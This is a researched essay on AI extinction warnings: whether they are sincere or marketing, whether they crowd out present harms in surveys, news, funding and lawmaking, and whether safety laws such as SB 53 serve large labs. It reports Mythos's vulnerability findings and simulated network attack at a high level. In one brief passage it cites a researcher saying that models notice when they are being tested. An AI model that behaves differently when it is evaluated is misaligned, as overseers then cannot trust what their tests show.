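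Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could often write working attacks to exploit them. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other organisations so they could repair their software before attackers got hold of anything similar.

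Outsiders could not check most of this at first, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps criminals. The examples Anthropic did publish were real. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Later in April, Mozilla said that a new version of Firefox fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and was the first model to complete it at all. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a well-run company would presumably have been harder to break into.

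The most interesting objection came from AISLE, a security firm with its own product to sell. It showed some of the faulty code to small, cheap models, and several of them spotted the same flaws as Mythos, which makes Mythos look less unusual. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant code for them, and finding the right place to look in millions of lines is a large part of the work.

OpenAI exaggerated the danger of its 2019 model, while Anthropic's central claim in 2026 was true. Anthropic did get publicity out of Mythos, but it also turned away most potential customers, although a company loses less revenue that way if it lacks the computing power to serve them all. Both warnings were about misuse, so neither outcome is much evidence about extinction. They do show that the publicity value of a frightening announcement is not a reliable sign of whether it is accurate.

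### Do investors pay for doom?

Serazio gives the clearest account of how talk of doom is supposed to attract investors. He argues that AI is extremely expensive to develop, and that investors will only fund it if they expect it to change almost everything. In his view, a program that might end civilisation also sounds capable of handling work emails. Jacobin's *Don't Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) likewise treats hype as built into an economy where venture capital dominates technology, because start-ups have little to show investors except a story about the future.

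The companies have indeed warned of danger and then got rich. *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026) complains that firms like Anthropic regularly issue such warnings and "then rake in tens of billions of dollars". On 19 November 2026, ten weeks after Coxon's posts, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the stock rose 17 percent on its first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

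So a chief executive can call for a slowdown, and a senior scientist can talk about AI killing all humans, without scaring investors away. This doesn't show that investors paid more because of such talk. They were buying a company whose models could do the work of expensive programmers, which would have been attractive without any talk of extinction.

An economist could test whether talk of doom helps AI companies by measuring how their shares move, compared with the rest of the market, in the hours after a prominent warning. Another could show fund managers or software buyers two versions of the same pitch, one of which mentions catastrophe, and ask what they would pay. The first method would not have worked on Anthropic in September, because its shares were not yet on the stock market. Without such results, the marketing argument relies on timing and on how plausible the mechanism sounds.

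AI companies' own advertisements are evidence against the idea that talk of doom is marketing. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes like efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The advertisements he describes offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. Companies apparently prefer to look useful and friendly to the public. Gizmodo argues that when companies say AI will take people's jobs, they are talking to investors, the government and the people who buy software for large companies. The same could be true of talk about extinction, which would explain why it is missing from the commercials.

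But they have also changed what they tell investors. In November 2023 Altman said he did not think we were all going to go extinct, and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* does not mention extinction. In October 2024 Amodei published a long essay on how wonderful the world could become with AI, while Anthropic was trying hard to raise money. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, published by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy in March 2026, recalls that extinction seemed to be all anyone in AI discussed in 2023 and observes that people have since moved on to using AI for work and children's birthday parties.

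The next month, a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house while carrying an anti-AI document. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, responded that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible", and that the industry needed to do a much better job of explaining why AI would be good for people. Gizmodo objected that OpenAI's own chief executive had talked about the end of the world.

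The irritation is understandable, but the marketing theory doesn't easily explain why AI companies raised far more money in the years when talk of extinction faded than they had before. Its defenders can reply that the companies no longer needed fear once they had revenue, or that fear had started to attract regulators and violent strangers. Both explanations are reasonable, but they imply that fear helped most when the laboratories were small, around 2015, and brought both benefits and drawbacks by the time the largest sums arrived.

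Some critics on the left think the accusation misses what matters. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, worry that dismissing doomerism as advertising, or AI as a bubble or a scam, falls "woefully short" as an explanation. A technology can be overhyped and still give its owners a great deal of power. Blix and Glimmer mention people whose visas the government revoked after AI tools flagged something they had said.

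### What a self-interested warning is worth

Suppose that insiders are mostly sincere and that their companies sometimes gain from what they say. How much should their warnings change anyone's mind?

The likelihood ratio is a standard way to measure how strongly a warning counts as evidence. It is the probability of the warning if the danger were serious, divided by its probability if the danger were slight. A ratio of 1 means the warning is no evidence. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more the warning should raise one's estimate of the danger.

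The numbers in this table are invented, and only the comparison between the rows matters. Someone might start out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is serious, or odds of 1 to 9.

| Invented case | Chance of the warning if the danger is serious | Chance if it is slight | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An executive who would give the same warning in any case | 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
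| An executive whose company gains from warning | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| A particular researcher who gives up a fortune to warn | 2% | 0.5% | 4 | 31% |

The last column is the odds multiplied by the ratio. For the researcher, odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 percent. The executive's warning is much weaker evidence because he would probably have given it anyway. It is still some evidence, unless money is his only reason for speaking.

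Executives' warnings about AI would be evidence against the danger only if executives were more likely to give them when the danger was slight than when it was serious. That is hard to believe, since real danger would give them an extra reason to speak. A motive to exaggerate therefore makes a warning less informative without making it false.

The same reasoning applies to people who reassure us. If warnings are good for business, Zuckerberg and Huang passed up a profit when they dismissed the danger, and we should take them more seriously. But if reassurance is good for business because it keeps regulators away, executives who warn are acting against their companies' financial interests. The answer may differ from one company to another, but a critic who discounts every warning as a sales pitch ought to examine just as closely what Nvidia gains from comparing AI to a microwave.

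The researcher's row in the table describes someone picked in advance, but we heard of Coxon only because he resigned. If 1,000 researchers work at the leading companies, the invented figures imply about 20 such resignations when the danger is serious and about 5 when it is slight, so a single resignation would suggest that the danger was slight. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have lost several prominent people over safety, but nobody knows how many departures to expect from a field that attracts anxious people.

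We also can't simply multiply the ratios when many insiders agree, because people who learned a belief from the same source are not independent witnesses. Karpf argues that insiders have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions, since nearly all of them belong to the rationalist community. "Nearly all" is too strong, because Hinton and Bengio do not come from it. But many insiders do read the same books and discuss their worries with one another, and Coxon first heard the argument at school, long before he saw an advanced model.

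Karpf is right in his main conclusion that we need not believe insiders just because they believe it themselves. Giving up a fortune proves that someone is sincere, but it is evidence of danger only if sincere people in that position can tell whether the danger is real. Researchers at the laboratories do have one advantage over the rest of us, because they see the models first. Coxon told Mills that today's models know when they are being tested and think about it, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". An outside tester with access to the models can check that claim, unlike a forecast of extinction.

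## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Even a sincere warning, like Jacob Coxon's, can do harm if it pushes something more important out of the news. Critics have made this complaint since 2023. That June, an editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial.

The complaint implies that present harms would get more of something if people talked less about extinction, but critics do not always say whether they mean public worry, news coverage, money or lawmakers' time. People can worry about two things at once, and newspapers can print more articles about AI, but a parliament cannot add many days to its calendar. So a survey can show that voters still care about biased algorithms without showing whether a minister has time to deal with them.

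*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* tests one version of the distraction claim, that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets executives and their companies dominate the debate, and turns legislators' attention to future systems. It finds little support for any of these effects and suggests that ChatGPT's success better explains the investment. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, so the evidence is worth examining separately.

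### Public worry

The best evidence on public worry comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants in the main groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about existential risks, another about immediate risks and another about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in how they were written.

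Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how reading about extinction changed the ratings. The p-value is the chance of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and when that many are tested, a few will look significant by chance.

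| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
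| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen, but only one of the seven did. In May, people who had read about extinction thought the impact of immediate harms would be 0.42 points smaller, a result that just missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. This result deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests, but it did not recur in June with a larger sample. Based on a calculation from the unadjusted p-value, the June results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

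People in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential harms could include human extinction.

The experiments have limits. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas newspaper readers see such stories for years. They also rated risks without having to choose between them, so a worried person could rate every risk highly. The control group read nothing, but critics complain that people read about extinction *instead of* discrimination. A better test would give people different news for months, then ask them to divide a fixed sum between campaigns. Hoes was more careful than the paper's title, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically"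 come at the expense of present ones.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly takes the experiments as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

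### News coverage

Very few news articles about harm from AI concern extinction, which casts some doubt on the claim that it has crowded other harms out of the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected English-language reports published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news outlets in 27 countries. It used a language model to find 16,312 articles that described harm from AI and to sort the harms into categories.

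Existential risks appeared in 7.2 percent of these articles. Discrimination and bias appeared in 13 percent, privacy in 13.6 percent, and economic harms such as job losses in about 25 percent. Environmental damage was the least common of the six main categories, at 1.9 percent. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-wing ones (9.1 percent versus 6.8 percent).

The same researchers later compared six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). In American outlets, the safety and failures of AI systems were among the three least covered types of risk, while misinformation took up about a fifth of the coverage in both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets.

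These counts are rough. Allaham and his colleagues could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so some of the newspapers that politicians read are probably missing. The language model often disagreed with human coders about categories. A passing mention also counts as much as a front-page story, so the counts don't measure prominence. According to an essay republished by Nieman Lab, Nirit Weiss-Blatt complains that some journalists put extinction first because it is frightening.

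The more serious problem is that an average over nearly three years cannot show whether talk of extinction displaced coverage of present harms. That would require comparing the number of stories about discrimination in the weeks before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments* cites some weak evidence against displacement, a 2023 analysis of Google searches in which interest in AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew while extinction was in the news. But interest in every aspect of AI was growing then, and the figures are too old to show the effect of Coxon's posts.

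### Money and researchers

Critics are right to point to the very large gap in funding. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The foundation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates what ten other funders give. Its figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting.

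The nearest equivalent for present harms is Humanity AI, an alliance of ten foundations. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, the alliance promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. That is about $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

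The individual grants differ even more. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports the alliance's first round of pooled grants, which included $500,000 each for DAIR, the AI Now Institute and TechEquity. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million, 320 times as much as each of those grants, for Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research.

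The two pools of funding do not correspond exactly to future and present harms. Some of the safety money goes to computer security, and the OpenAI Foundation, which the *Bulletin* mentions, also funds work on how AI affects young people. AI ethics also receives money from sources other than Humanity AI.

But concern about extinction diverted money from DAIR only if a donor was ready to fund DAIR and then changed their mind, and a large funding gap doesn't show that this happened. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its other main causes include global health and farm animal welfare, so if it stopped funding AI safety, it would more likely spend the money on malaria nets than on audits of hiring software.

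The foundations that fund AI ethics seem to be giving more. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from about $110,000 a year to about $440,000. Both groups might have received even more without the talk of extinction, but the grants provide no evidence of that.

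Concern about extinction more plausibly diverts researchers from present harms than it diverts grants. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to pay higher salaries to compete for talent, and a young computer scientist who wants to do good may take a better-paid job in AI safety. Nobody seems to have measured how many safety researchers would otherwise have worked on discrimination.

Published papers give some indication. Silva and Oduro found that AI safety grew from 0.5 percent of the papers at their ten conferences in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking ethics. But the conferences devoted to ethics and society also grew, from 138 papers in 2020 to 459 in 2025, slightly faster than the ten conferences as a whole. They might have grown faster still without competition from AI safety.

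There is also little academic research on extinction from AI. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large scholarly databases and ended up with 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. People who worry about extinction publish much of their work outside peer-reviewed journals, but so few papers cannot have taken much journal space from research on present harms.

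### Lawmakers' time

Bareis and colleagues think the extinction narrative is already shaping policy. They point out that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in September 2023. Yoshua Bengio later chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic dangers.

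Some of their evidence is poor. They say that Marc Andreessen and his allies helped make extinction a central concern of American policy, but Andreessen thinks the danger is imaginary. Concern about more ordinary harms also helped defeat SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes, which Governor Newsom vetoed partly because it overlooked the risks of smaller, specialised models.

American state governments, which make most of the country's AI law, have shown little concern about humans losing control of AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared the risks in the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published any with those in a database of 65 research documents. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 61 percent of the committees' reports. None of the reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human interests, although 48 percent of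 the research documents did.

Some present harms also got little attention. Only 16 percent of the reports mentioned environmental damage, and the same share mentioned the concentration of power. Talk of extinction can hardly have displaced these harms in reports that never mentioned it. Enthusiasm for AI is a more likely explanation, since the committees discussed benefits in more depth than risks and mentioned no risks at all for agriculture.

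By 2024, states had passed more than 131 AI-related laws, none of them on catastrophic risk from frontier models. California and New York each passed a law on that risk in 2025. Silva and Oduro cite these states' policies as evidence that attention has shifted away from present harms. But American legislators also dealt with present harms that year.

| Law | Signed | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Take It Down Act | May 2025 | Sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes |
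| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | June 2025 | Deliberate discrimination and incitement to self-harm |
| Illinois law on AI therapy | August 2025 | Chatbots acting as therapists |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Catastrophic risk from frontier models |
| California SB 243 | October 2025 | Companion chatbots and suicidal users |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Serious harm from frontier models |

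Several of these took effect in 2026. The Texas and California laws began to apply in January, and since May websites have had to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours of a valid complaint. In Britain, creating such images became a crime in February, after the Grok scandal.

California passed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks from AI, and SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, in the same session. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill against "robot bosses" that autumn, but he objected that it was too broad and would burden businesses, not that superintelligence was more urgent. In August 2025, Colorado likewise postponed its law against algorithmic discrimination after companies complained about it.

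The evidence from Europe supports the critics a little more. The EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. Three months later, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, by up to 16 months. We would expect this pattern if talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms. However, the Commission's reasons were that the technical standards were not ready and that European companies needed relief.

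### The summit at Bletchley Park

The critics' strongest example is the AI Safety Summit that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its four sessions on risks covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability, loss of control, and effects on society. Elections, bias, crime and inequality were all included in the session on society. In an open letter, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including British and American union federations, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and complained that it had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI.

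The government had chosen this agenda deliberately, saying that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias, misinformation and job losses. This is a reasonable way to divide up the work if those bodies do it. Britain was doing some of it. The Online Safety Act, which made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes, had become law a week before the summit. In Washington, President Biden had just signed an executive order that covered discrimination, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous models. On the day the summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris asked in a London speech whether it is not existential for an old man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

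Talk of extinction clearly set the agenda at the Bletchley summit. It is less clear that it drew attention away from present harms, because Sunak would probably not have invited 28 governments to a summit on problems such as biased hiring software.

The summit's most lasting product was Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was a loss for people who study discrimination. But the government set up a new team in the institute to work on criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child abuse, which are also present harms. Britain has still not passed a law on frontier models.

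The agenda did not last internationally either. The next summit, in Seoul in 2024, added innovation and inclusion. Much of the Paris summit in February 2025 was about jobs, the environment and investment, and Vice President JD Vance told attendees that he had not come to talk about AI safety. This time Dario Amodei complained of a "missed opportunity".

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which criticises a central argument for existential risk, cites the Bletchley summit as one sign of unprecedented political concern and says that such concern needs a correspondingly strong argument. That is fair, because whether the summit's two days were too long to spend on catastrophe depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

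### Do worries about AI reinforce one another?

Talk of extinction might even help reduce present harms. Someone who starts to worry about AI for one reason may become more willing to regulate it for others, and some rules address both kinds of harm. A whistleblower law protects engineers who report biased models as well as those who report dangerous ones. Arvind Narayanan, who had made the distraction argument, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about it. He thought AI ethics and AI safety campaigners had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

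The experiments offer a little support. In February 2024, people who had read about extinction also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. But the effect in June was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

Better AI models make people worry more about both extinction and their jobs, so the two concerns would rise together even if neither affected the other. To tell whether one affects the other, researchers need events that raise concern about extinction without changing the technology. Coxon's resignation is a good candidate, since no new model came with it. In the following weeks, stories about discrimination and deepfakes should have fallen below their usual level if talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and risen above it if the worries reinforce one another.

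To test whether attention to extinction risk displaces legislation on present harms, one could compare committees that spent a session on a frontier-model bill with similar committees that did not, and see which passed more bills on hiring algorithms or surveillance. To test the effect on funding, one could look at foundations that took up AI safety after years of funding AI ethics. If they cut their ethics grants to pay for safety grants, the critics would have the example of diverted money that they need.

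On present evidence, talk of extinction probably does not reduce public worry about present harms, at least in the short term. The case that it crowds out news coverage of those harms looks weak, though nobody has tested the weeks that matter. Safety organisations have far more money than their critics, but mostly did not get it at the critics' expense, though they may well have drawn some researchers away from work on present harms. Lawmakers have kept passing laws against present harms, and where those laws stalled, business opposition was a bigger reason than fear of extinction. The distraction claim holds best for specialised bodies with a fixed agenda, such as a two-day summit or a testing institute, where time spent on loss of control leaves less for other topics.

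## Do AI safety rules serve the largest companies and their funders?

Business opposition has stalled several laws on present harms, but critics on the right and the left suspect that the biggest AI companies can tolerate laws on catastrophic risk and may even profit from them, which would be regulatory capture.

### How a rule can help the companies it binds

Safety rules can favor large companies partly because a fixed compliance cost is a smaller burden for them. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to employ a compliance team that costs $5 million a year. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend a quarter of it on the team. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the team would add about 0.0125% to this spending. If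 the law also keeps new competitors out, the large company may gain more from it than it spends on compliance.

In 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media, Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that a larger company "inherently just has the resources" to follow more rules and that a smaller one might find it harder, according to Reason. Europe's privacy law, which applied to both small and large firms, took effect that May. Rebecca Janssen and other economists later estimated that it caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave and halved the number of new ones.

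Large companies also help write the rules. They employ lobbyists and many of the engineers who understand the technology, and a legislator's office may have nobody who can tell whether the companies' advice is self-serving.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked for regulators in Washington, described a coalition that often gets regulations passed. Some southern American states banned shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups never had to meet, but the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers had money to give them.

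Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". His Baptists are the people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source software. He expects the bootleggers to get their way because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive. He also thinks that anyone who is paid a salary or grants to worry about AI is probably a bootlegger. The same reasoning about financial interest applies to Andreessen, whose firm owns stakes in start-ups that AI laws might burden.

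A law can be good even if companies that profit from it support it. DuPont, the largest maker of the gases that damaged the ozone layer, began to support international limits on them in the 1980s, when it expected to sell the substitutes, and the limits were still a good idea. The American Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 are more suspicious. They effectively required new coal power stations to install scrubbers to clean their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists had pushed for this, and so had Eastern mining interests, which would otherwise have lost sales to cleaner coal from the West. It therefore makes sense to look for parts of a rule that protect a company and do nothing for anyone else.

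### Two versions of the charge

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He repeated the charge in September 2026, when he challenged big AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*), and again in November, when Amodei proposed new legislation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his objection that the proposals involve "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Sacks thinks the proposals would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

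Dave Karpf makes a related charge from the left in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He wants AI development to slow down, but he thinks all the regulations Anthropic calls for happen to give it an advantage. Anthropic has invited in outside evaluators, whom he compares to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He argues that bank examiners are effective only because the government can punish the bank. Karpf wants AI companies to be liable when their products hack websites, with enforcement strict enough to make the companies fear "being fined out of existence".

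Sacks and Karpf have a similar view of Anthropic's motives, but their arguments imply that large companies would favour different laws. They would favour heavy rules that small firms cannot afford if Sacks is right, and light rules that they can easily satisfy if Karpf is right.

### Which companies backed which laws

California's SB 1047 was the most demanding of the three main state bills. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test for catastrophic dangers and keep the ability to shut a model down, and they could have faced lawsuits if they failed to take reasonable care. Safety nonprofits, unions and Hollywood actors supported it.

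Anthropic said it would support the bill only if Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, made changes. In July 2024 the company asked him to drop a planned state agency and to limit the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted much of this. Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. Newsom vetoed the bill.

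Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure. Before the final vote, he removed a requirement for outside audits, and Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. New York's RAISE Act also became milder. Governor Kathy Hochul got the legislature to agree to cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and to bring the text much closer to California's.

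| Company | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025, signed) | RAISE Act (2025, signed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Got it weakened, then gave it qualified support | Endorsed it | Criticised an early text, welcomed the final one |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Welcomed the final version |
| Meta | Opposed it | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step | Opposed it through trade groups |
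| Google | Opposed it | Opposed it through trade groups | Opposed it through trade groups |
| Andreessen's firm, a16z | Opposed it | Criticised it | Opposed it |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | No prominent position | No prominent position |

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, as did Andreessen, who says such rules exist to protect the largest companies. If heavy rules suited those companies, they should have supported the bill. Their opposition is strong evidence against Sacks's version, though it doesn't quite refute it, because a large company might prefer no rule to one that burdens it, even if the rule burdens its small rivals more.

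The table fits Karpf's version better. The companies became more supportive as the laws became less strict, and Anthropic, which supported the most regulation, also helped weaken the strictest bill. But in 2024 Anthropic wanted the courts to act mainly after a disaster, which is fairly close to the liability Karpf prefers.

Musk is the exception. He had warned about AI for a decade, so his support for SB 1047 may have been sincere. But his company was also well behind OpenAI at the time, so he might not have minded a law that slowed the leaders down.

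### What a start-up owes under SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties apply only to those who, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

A start-up with 30 employees and $20 million in revenue that trained a model from scratch with 5×10²⁴ operations would have no obligations under these rules. To reach the first threshold, it would have to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, twenty times as many. An Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so this would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments.

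| Duty | Start-up, 5×10²⁴ operations | Start-up, 2×10²⁶ operations, $60 million revenue | Large developer, 2×10²⁶ operations, $5 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new frontier model, such as its intended uses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days | No | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid retaliating against staff who report catastrophic dangers | No | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous channel |
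| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from models used internally | No | No | Yes |
| Pay up to $1 million per violation of the law | No | No | Yes |

The fixed-cost argument was right about Europe's privacy law, but it mostly fails against SB 53, because a start-up that can raise $140 million for a training run can afford to publish a web page about the result. There is some doubt about a start-up that adapts a very large model somebody else trained. The law's definition counts the original training run as well as later modifications, and it is unclear whose training run it means.

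Karpf's complaint about weak penalties applies here. At its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend $1 million on computing in about 13 minutes. A company that badly wanted to hide something could easily pay the fine, though it might care more about the publicity.

### When the compute threshold fails

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that cast doubt on the first threshold. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on LessWrong, quotes the remark that many "used considerably less" and adds that Anthropic confirmed the count includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

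SB 53 requires developers to publish a report for each new frontier model, so Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models without publishing one. It publishes long reports anyway, but the law is meant to bind companies that would rather not. Anthropic is presumably still a frontier developer, since it needs only one model above the law's compute threshold to qualify. Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the LessWrong discussion, thinks Mythos and Fable were probably above it.

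A fixed threshold also gets weaker every time training becomes more efficient. Nesov guesses that the methods that became available in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective. A model that once took 3×10²⁶ operations to train would then take 10²⁶, and another improvement of the same size would cut that to about 3×10²⁵, well below California's threshold.

This matters even more for a treaty, because several plans for slowing AI internationally would have inspectors watch large computing clusters and ignore small ones. backslashN worries that clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to build dangerous models, if they are not already. Another participant concludes that secret projects would be easier than the designers of one such plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov is less worried, because the most dangerous capabilities may still need more computing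 power than those clusters have.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations for models from large developers, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that 10²⁶ was a starting point when the company backed SB 53. He also wants rules to take account of what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes it trains its models more efficiently.

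If he is right, Anthropic is asking for a rule that would burden it more than its rivals, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of capture. But laboratories mostly keep their training figures secret, so outsiders can't check the comparison. His claim also flattered a company that had sold shares to the public fifteen days earlier.

Sacks has a better argument here than he does against SB 53. A developer knows before training starts whether its model will cross a compute threshold. A rule based on what models can do would match the danger more closely, but a developer cannot know what its model can do without testing it, and good tests are expensive. Lawmakers could spare small firms this expense by keeping the revenue threshold, but the rule would then miss a small firm with a dangerous model. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about small models that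 anyone can download and alter. A public laboratory could avoid most of this problem by testing small firms' models for free, though taxpayers would have to pay.

### Rival political committees

Most of the election money that the industry's donors had announced by February 2026 went to the side opposing AI safety laws. If these laws mainly served the largest companies, one would expect the industry's money to support them.

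| Political committee | Main donors | Sums | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | a16z, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman with his wife Anna, at least $25 million each | Said it raised $125 million in 2025 | A single light national rulebook in place of state laws |
| Meta's committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project | Meta | $65 million | State candidates who favour the AI industry |
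| Public First Action and its allied committees | Anthropic, $20 million | Hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million | Candidates who favour AI safeguards |

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. Early advertisements against him were about immigration enforcement, because he had once worked for Palantir, a software company that supplies the American immigration service. Joe Lonsdale, one of the committee's backers, co-founded Palantir.

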